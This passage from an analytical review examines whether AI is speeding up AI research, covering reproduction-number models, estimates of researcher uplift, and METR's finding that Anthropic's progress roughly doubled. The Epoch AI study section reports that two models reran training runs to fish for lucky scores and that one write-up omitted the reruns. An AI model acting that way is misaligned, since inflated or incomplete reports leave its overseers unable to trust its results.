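Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition from the study of stability. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa/σ

Here a is the gain in research productivity that a small improvement in AI could bring, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose a better model could make research 4 percent more productive, a quarter of that gain is lost before it reaches the next system, and the improvement makes further progress 2 percent harder. Dividing the remaining 3 percent by 2 percent gives an R of 1.5. Because R is above 1, the effect of an initial gain grows from one generation of models to the next; if R were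 below 1, the effect would fade.

In Burtsev's basic model, the formula for R does not include the overall pace of research. A company that doubles its staff and chips gains from better AI twice as fast but also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so R stays the same. Extra compute could still raise R indirectly, for instance by letting more AI-generated ideas reach the next system.

Crossing the threshold may also produce no immediate sign. An improvement has to go through a full development cycle before it helps with the next one, which limits how fast gains can grow. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, an initial gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however many researchers the company has. Growth this slow would be easy to mistake for the normal progress of a good year.

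In one of Burtsev's scenarios, which he calls weakly supercritical, AI's multiplier on research productivity keeps growing after R falls back below the critical point of 1. The multiplier is about 1.2 when R first rises above 1. R peaks at about 1.06 and stays above 1 for roughly five years, by which time the multiplier is about 1.9. A warning set to trigger at a multiplier of 2 would therefore come just after the self-amplifying period had ended. During those five years the pace of progress rises by only about 1 percent, because nearly all of the extra productivity goes into offsetting harder research. By the time AI is broadly as capable as people, the multiplier has reached about 3.4 and R has fallen to about 0.75.

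The parameters in this scenario are illustrative, and Burtsev doesn't claim they describe any real company, but one example is enough to show that no fixed value of the multiplier can mark the critical point in general. Feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees acceleration. A scenario with stronger feedback starts above the threshold and goes from broadly human-level AI to superintelligence in less than six months. Progress can also be fast without self-amplifying feedback. In a third scenario, R never gets near 1, yet AI's help still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

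Measurements inside one company might also miss the threshold because laboratories build on each other's work. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published papers and software. Neither laboratory's internal feedback would sustain itself, but together they have an R of 1.1. Burtsev finds that an open network of this kind can go from human-level AI to superintelligence faster than closed laboratories that put more effort into research.

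### The case that the loop is too weak

The most detailed sceptical case is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* by the writer Ramez Naam (2026). Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He refers to Cunningham and colleagues' model, where a shortfall of that size would mean a gain of 1.5 to 3 percent per ECI point, or a total uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points. This is close to Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 for the true labor uplift at Anthropic in the spring. The gap between Naam's figure and the 9 percent therefore seems to reflect disagreement more about how much AI has helped researchers so far than about how feedback works.

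Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sums up four arguments Naam gives for a weak loop. AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the one before. Faster progress requires exponentially more compute and money. And in September, Naam saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

Diminishing returns are the best known of these. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But r already accounts for this. With r at 1.2, each software doubling takes 78 percent more work than the one before, but it still arrives sooner because the workforce has doubled. Exponentially rising costs prevent acceleration only if they rise faster than AI can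 meet them, or if AI cannot meet them at all, as with the cost of chips.

Naam's doubts about large teams of AI agents are harder to answer. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he argues that running many agents in parallel brings smaller gains than people expect. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could already run the equivalent of at least two million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than current models. If most of those copies had the same ideas, λ would be well below 1, and with β close to 1, r would be too. The loop could still sustain itself if new systems thought better or faster as well as being more numerous, but the large numbers of copies cited in arguments for an explosion would matter much less.

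The shortage of chips is a separate problem. Whitfill and Wu found that researchers can make up for missing compute if small experiments are informative, but hardly at all if experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let experiments run on less compute. If researchers learn to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, for example, anyone with a laptop can experiment at that size. This is a good answer unless experiments have to grow with the best models. In that case, the same efficiency gains let a company train a larger model on its existing chips, and an experiment close to that size uses as much compute as before.

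How much small experiments reveal is therefore the main thing to find out. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, which is encouraging for the loop. But predicting how a known method will perform is easier than discovering which new methods will work at full size. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI capability is

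C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, and raising it further achieves nothing until the company buys more chips. Automated researchers could then make one large advance and stall. Revenue from that advance might pay for the chips, so acceleration could continue through the economy, at the speed at which people build factories and power plants.

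Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Companies have partly got around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from those that pass a check. AI research has many such checks, since an agent can measure whether a change makes training faster. Biology has fewer, and its experiments are slow. A loop could therefore sustain itself in the skills that AI research needs while other abilities lagged behind.

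Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, uses the same fact to answer the argument that AI can only do short pieces of research. AI went from failing at simple arithmetic to solving famous open problems in about three years, once it could practice on problems with checkable answers. Smith quotes Patel as saying that AI research is surprisingly similar, because progress often comes from great persistence and from connecting ideas in neighboring fields. The comparison is persuasive for the parts of AI research that a quick test can score. But a choice of research direction may not show results for months, and some AI results, unlike proofs, take a thousand chips to check.

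In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, thinks self-improvement is real and expected a year or more of rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff. The word "lossy" fits Burtsev's χ, the fraction of a potential gain that reaches the next system. If half of every gain is lost in failed experiments, reviews and training runs, AI has to be twice as helpful as it would be without those losses for the loop to sustain itself.

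Even past the critical point, the loop may not produce the runaway growth that the simplest equations suggest. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time each cycle takes quickly approaches zero. Training the largest models can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson suggest that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could train a system in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more capable. If training runs stop getting shorter, progress could still accelerate for a while, even faster than exponentially, without rising vertically.

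Naam's remaining argument, that there has been no acceleration, is weaker now than when he made it. METR's November estimate for Anthropic is evidence against the claim that AI hasn't changed the pace, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, since a doubling is quite possible below the critical point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research is still below that point, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching it.

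Better data could narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute to see which limits progress. That would be expensive, and a cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

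## Estimating how much AI speeds up researchers

How close AI research is to self-sustaining feedback depends partly on how much AI already helps researchers. Estimates of labor uplift at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 range widely, from about 1.55 to 4. Nobody can observe what the same researchers would have produced without AI, so every method involves guessing, and the guesses err in different directions.

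### What staff report

The highest figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic asked them to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was around 4x. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the wording, but it found the overall claim plausible.

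Fewer than 20 people answered the company's earlier surveys, which appeared in the system cards (reports that accompany new models) for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The 16 who rated Opus 4.6 gave answers from 1.3x to 8x. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives their median as 2x and their mean as 2.5x, and calculates that the rise to 4x would amount to about sixteenfold growth a year. That growth rate means little because the number of respondents went from 16 to 130 between the two polls. Todd also doubts the 4x figure itself, because an informal survey attracts the people who use AI most.

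In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the granularity of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

In METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates of AI's uplift were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. The median respondent remembered an uplift in value of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x in March 2026 and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The median respondent also said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. This is consistent with AI being valuable to employees, but their answers are a poor guide to its full value because their employers receive most of the benefit.

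The respondents were far from a random sample. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and more than a third of respondents were academics or doctoral students, whose work may differ a lot from work at an AI company. The answers to two of the questions also conflicted noticeably. Someone who thinks the same work would take twice as long without AI should also think that AI accounts for half of its value.

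METR examined the seven people who claimed an uplift of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could see public results from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the value of what they produced. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about an earlier METR experiment in which programmers had badly misjudged how much AI helped them, and may have adjusted their answers accordingly.

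### Trials with and without AI

METR paid 16 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects between February and June 2025. They listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The developers took 19 percent longer on the tasks where they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

The slowdown result is now out of date. It was measured with early-2025 tools, and many of the developers had little experience with them. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the records still matters, because most estimates of uplift inside AI companies are based on what people believe.

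METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They completed more than 800 tasks. The last column below converts the change in time into a speed:

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x |
| 10 of the original group, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22x |
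| 47 new developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect, and METR considers both unreliable. By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users tended to stay out of the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

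Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, so those tenfold speedups are missing from the data. Another participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. Timing tasks had also become difficult because people often worked on something else while an agent ran.

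These problems get worse as AI improves, because a trial needs people willing to work without it. METR tried to avoid this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model (giving it further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

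This is the improvement from one model to the next, so it doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this task, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast. A series of such comparisons could still show how quickly uplift is growing, even if its starting level is unknown. The task also suits AI well, because an agent can time the program after every change.

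METR has also tried to estimate time savings without an experiment, using 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code. An AI judge estimated how long each piece of work would have taken a person. METR (2026) checked the judge on 34 samples and found that its estimates were on average within a factor of two or three of human ones. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over thousands of transcripts, but a consistent bias would remain. A bias by a factor of 2.6 would be enough to account for the difference between an uplift of 1.55 and one of 4.

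### Counting code

Counting lines of code doesn't require estimating a counterfactual. The average number of lines Anthropic's contributors merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

Anthropic accepts that this count overstates the productivity gain, but Kwa argues that labor uplift was still probably above 2. His simplest estimate is the square root of 8, or about 2.83, which assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time and that AI has helped with nothing else.

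This estimate is too low because it assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.2. The assumption that coding is half the job is less secure, because Kwa chose that share as roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If coding were only a third of the job, the same formula would give an uplift of 2, the cube root of 8.

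Kwa's result depends little on how well code substitutes for other work, but he finds very poor substitution hard to reconcile with the eightfold increase in code. If each new piece of code were useless without a matching amount of other work, sensible researchers would at most double their code, however fast AI could write it. With slightly better substitution (an elasticity of 0.3), AI would have to make coding 114 times faster to explain the eightfold increase, and researchers would spend only 3.5 percent of their time coding. Kwa concludes that substitution must be easier than that. Another possible explanation is that people are writing a lot of code that isn't worth writing.

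Kwa then accounts for AI helping more with low-stakes code, such as a quick script, than with code for a large training run, which lowers his estimate of uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. All of these figures still depend on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and he sees three ways that could be wrong.

AI may write more lines of code than people do for the same task. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code when the line count was 2.5 times its old level, and the count has more than tripled since.

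People may also write code that does something new but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. And people may spend more time coding than is good for their research, because coding with AI is fun.

Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible, but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. The real increase in code would then be closer to 2.5-fold, which by Kwa's simplest formula means an uplift of about 1.6.

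Rush also questions which people the count covers. Anthropic averages over everyone who has contributed code in the past year, and Kwa accepts that research uplift would be lower if the gains were concentrated in jobs unrelated to research. The dispute is over whether useful code per researcher has at least quadrupled, which would imply an uplift of at least 2, the square root of 4. The counted increase is eightfold, so it falls below fourfold if discounted by more than a factor of 2, and Rush's guesses discount it by more than that. Kwa's argument makes an uplift above 2 quite likely but does not establish it. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how much of its AI-written code is padding.

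### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI than about what they gain from it. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices outside customers pay. The heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 a day. Until June, all the agents in the research organization together ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor.

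About three agent days for each human day do not imply an uplift of about 4, because an agent day measures running time, and some of that time goes into failed attempts. Even if every agent day were as good as a human one, the agents would only add parallel labor. If each doubling of the workforce raises effective labor by 50 percent, 4.1 times as many workers do only about 2.3 times as much work.

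High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. The agents succeeded more often than in January on tasks at several levels of difficulty, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers asked fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong.

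Each active experimenter also ran more experiments in August than at any time since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025. The company had much more compute by then, so only part of that increase can be due to AI. OpenAI acknowledges this and expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than the usage figures.

### Tests on research problems

If code output has risen eightfold and coding used to be half the job, an uplift of 4 would mean that AI had also doubled researchers' output in the other half, since √8 × √2 = 4. That half includes choosing experiments, interpreting results and knowing when to give up. Tests in which AI does research by itself give some idea of how much it could help there.

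AI does best when it can check its own progress. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. More recently, METR (2026) relied largely on a similar test to judge Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results.

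Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgment. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, this judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The advice would be very useful to researchers about to make a mistake, but they would have to know when to take it.

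Longer projects have given conflicting results. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent of it, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

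In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a better method of post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's did not improve performance. By a more generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 percent, but its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied existing techniques.

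Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up left the reruns out. Researchers have to check everything such agents report, which uses up some of the time the agents save.

Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better, but did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. So coming up with the idea is only part of the difficulty.

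The human invention was a demanding standard, because Epoch could pick a published success in hindsight from everything researchers had tried. Many good researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fail to match it too. The study of unpublished conference papers that Salvaggio describes avoids some of this problem, because the scientists judged whether the agents' work was good enough to publish. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a research digest, reports that the agents had six days and that their two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, clear rejections. The agents made no substantial progress on the research questions, stuck with failed approaches, and misjudged what was worth publishing.

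Agents that fail alone can still greatly help someone who notices when they are stuck, so none of these results sets an upper limit on labor uplift. But these results make it hard to believe that AI had doubled the output of the non-coding half of research by March 2026, months before most of these tests.

### Why Greenblatt estimated 1.55

Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Greenblatt estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI was making research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. After the announcement, in his post for Redwood Research, he raised his engineering estimate to about 1.75 in response to the new evidence and put the speedup for all research labor at about 1.55. He rejected the 4x figure, though he had low confidence in his own number.

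Greenblatt's main reason was that nobody outside the company could tell what the 4x meant. Anthropic had said almost nothing about how the question was worded or how long people spent answering it. A respondent might have meant only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim than a serial uplift of 4. He also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail believed the uplift was closer to 1.5 than to 4.

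METR's findings suggest that two ordinary errors could explain most of the gap. In the 2025 trial, developers thought tasks took 20 percent less time with AI, but they took 19 percent more, so developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would turn a true 2.7x speedup into a reported 4x. In METR's survey, the median answer for speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the answers for value. Dividing 2.7 by those ratios gives an uplift of 1.3 to 1.8, and Greenblatt's estimate is in the middle of that range.

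This is only a rough check. Anthropic tried to hold the kind of project fixed in its question, which should have removed some of the difference between speed and value. Its staff also have far more practice with AI than the developers in the trial had.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave a much lower figure than his staff. He said on a podcast in February 2026 that coding models provided perhaps a 15 to 20 percent total speedup, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. If he meant overall progress, Greenblatt's formula converts this to a labor uplift of 1.4 to 1.6. Todd reports that the AI Futures Project had an estimate similar to Greenblatt's. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but these are all informed guesses, and none is based on measured research output. For spring 2026, anything from 1.5 to 2.5 seems reasonable, with Kwa's estimate at the top of the range.

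Greenblatt said in advance that if he came to believe the 4x figure, his median forecast for AI that could automate coding would shorten from four years away to about 1.3 years. His median for AI that matched people at AI research would shorten from five years to about 2.5. Most of the change would come from learning that AI was already further along than he had thought.

A labor uplift close to 4 is more plausible for the autumn. METR's November assessment corresponds to AI making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which requires a labor uplift of about 3.7 under Greenblatt's formula. Either uplift more than doubled within six months of Greenblatt's estimate, or part of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI had another cause, such as the extra research compute that Tadepalli emphasizes.

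## Estimating how much faster AI capabilities are improving

Surveys and code counts estimate how much more researchers achieve with AI, but an analyst can instead start with the models they produce. The analyst measures how much a company's models improve each year, checks whether the pace has changed, and estimates how much of the change AI caused. This avoids asking researchers to imagine doing their jobs without AI. But it requires a single scale for ability, and progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI's help.

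### Putting many tests on one scale

No single benchmark works as that scale for long. Models score near zero on a hard new test and near 100 percent a year or two later, after which the test can't separate good models from better ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Its statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams.

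Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the method for a similar index of mathematical ability. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, so analysts can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests. The ECI treats whole benchmarks much as this formula treats questions. Its units are arbitrary: Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

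If a is 1, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises this to 73 percent, but going from three units above the difficulty to four raises it only from 95 to 98 percent. The index can therefore show steady improvement that is hard to see in raw scores. However, when models get nearly everything right, a few badly written questions can shift the ability estimate a lot.

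ECI points roughly track the logarithm of effective compute, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth, and a line twice as steep means effective compute doubles twice as often. The ratio of two slopes is therefore an estimate of how much overall progress has sped up, but not of how much AI contributed to the speedup.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called AECI, which includes models it hasn't released. This matters because a company can use a new model for months before outsiders see it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had earlier estimated the acceleration at about 1.7x in a system card, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9x. He thinks someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in pace.

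### An earlier acceleration, without much help from AI

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. A flexible curve can always fit old data well, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early models, checked it mainly against results from the next six months, then added another model and repeated.

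Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remained uncertain.

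WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers.

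The acceleration began in 2024, when AI was giving researchers little help. A new training method can evidently make the index rise twice as fast without AI speeding up AI research, so a steeper slope alone is weak evidence of self-improvement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better data for its assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

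METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, during METR's work, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and Amodei called for the industry to slow down. A finding of rapid progress could have helped both the share sale and the call for a slowdown, which is a good reason to have outsiders check it.

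The assessment compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI slope | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI slope under other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Slope with models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x, with 1.3x or 3x no surprise |

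A speedup of 1.9x means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one year. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from another of Anthropic's leading indicators, and that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project agreed on "about twice". This judgment applies to well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks. METR is unsure how closely benchmark scores track broader ability, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

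METR offers two explanations for the 1.4x, the most awkward figure in the table. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that its models were improving faster before October 2025 than AECI suggests and that their improvement has sped up less since. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to how fast Anthropic is improving. The first explanation would be a reason to lower the estimate, while the second would leave it near 1.9x.

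METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclosed what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers cannot check how strongly that evidence supports the conclusions. METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

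### A steeper line or a single jump

*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redraws the public graph with different trend lines to show that other interpretations are possible. A company that trains an unusually large model gets a one-off gain, and a straight line drawn through that gain will look like a faster pace. Suppose AECI normally rises 15 points a year and rose 29 in the last year. If five of those points came from a single jump in model size, the other 24 would mean a speedup of 1.6x.

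That is close to what dprkay found. Allowing for a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks later, once researchers had had time to use the model. He guessed that progress had recently reached about 2x after running at about 1.5x for much of 2026. The data are too sparse to confirm this, but the refits make a speedup somewhat below 2x for the whole year quite believable.

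nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still in use in November 2026, raises a more serious problem. The acceleration of 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which pulled ahead of everyone else and so set the pace for the field. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. The frontier has not sped up twice, to four times its original pace. Each company has had one doubling, and nobody credited OpenAI's to AI agents. Anthropic's could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the successes, arriving a year later.

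METR accepts part of this, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It credits AI mainly with keeping progress fast since then. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and that was well before agents were much use to researchers, so Anthropic's sustained pace is not enough to show that AI is responsible. METR may have good grounds for its view, because it saw compute figures for each type of training and heard from the researchers, but the public can't assess those grounds.

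### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, 80 percent of the increase corresponds to a 1.8x speedup from AI. If the contributions are instead treated as factors that multiply, the speedup from AI is 2^0.8, or about 1.7x, the figure that the AI 2027 team later used.

METR is confident that the simplest alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, was not the cause, but several others remain. A company can move compute from one kind of training to another without raising the total, or it can hire more people. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, according to dprkay, and another favored a non-AI factor whose description is redacted.

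Analysts also can't reliably estimate software progress by just subtracting compute's contribution from total progress. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some of the assumptions behind estimates of software progress could change the results by nearly a factor of ten.

Tadepalli accepts the doubling and disputes the 80 percent. His argument concerns experiment compute, which METR's statement about training compute does not cover. In Greenblatt's formula, where labor has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45, the value of one more chip is proportional to

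(labor / compute)^0.55

If AI multiplies labor by K, each chip becomes worth K^0.55 times as much. The company should then add chips until compute has also grown K-fold, when an extra chip is again worth only what it costs. Labor then accounts for 55 percent of their combined contribution and compute for 45 percent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of Tadepalli's post, gives the resulting split as 44 percent of the acceleration for AI, 36 percent for compute and 20 percent unexplained.

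The calculation assumes that extra chips cost the same however many Anthropic wants, which is probably false. Anthropic has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. But the price would have to rise a lot for METR's figure to be right. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the cost of an extra chip goes up about 2.5 times with each doubling of experiment compute. Anthropic would then have made less than a third of the adjustment that is optimal in the simple model. With a labor uplift of 4, for example, it would have raised experiment compute only about 1.5-fold instead of fourfold.

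The 80 percent figure could also hold if labor's exponent were much larger. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible because AI companies seem to spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests that labor's exponent is, if anything, below 0.55. He also cites METR's interviews, in which one researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". That remark supports the idea that faster researchers want more chips, but not that Anthropic gave them K times as many.

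The two estimates may answer different questions. METR may have estimated AI's effect by imagining Anthropic without AI assistance and without the extra experiments that AI made worth running. It would then count everything lost as AI's contribution, including the benefit of the extra chips. Tadepalli credits AI only with the increase in labor and counts the chips separately. He suggests this difference as a charitable reading of METR, and it would make both estimates defensible.

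The larger share is better for judging whether self-improvement has begun to affect the pace, because the company would have had little use for the chips without AI. Tadepalli's split is better for deciding whether to limit experiment compute, because a limit would remove those chips. However, he infers his estimate from what a sensible company would do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. A series of such figures starting before October 2025 would show whether experiment compute grew faster as AI became more useful.

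### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

In Cotra's view, METR's result is the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps:

1. Anthropic's overall progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.
2. Software is only part of overall progress, and labor is only part of what drives software, so AI must have raised effective labor by much more: 4 to 9 times at first, and perhaps 10 times by now because ideas have become harder to find.
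3. Better AI will raise the uplift further, which will bring still better AI sooner.

If this continues to compound, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The tenfold uplift depends heavily on the first step. METR's range for the speedup is wide, and converting it to a labor uplift makes it wider, because Cotra squares the software multiplier. The table below assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration and that software used to supply two thirds of overall progress. The last column shows what happens if the company increases its experiment compute in step with AI's help, as Tadepalli thinks it did:

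| Overall speedup | Labor uplift needed, no extra compute | Labor uplift needed, compute rises in step |
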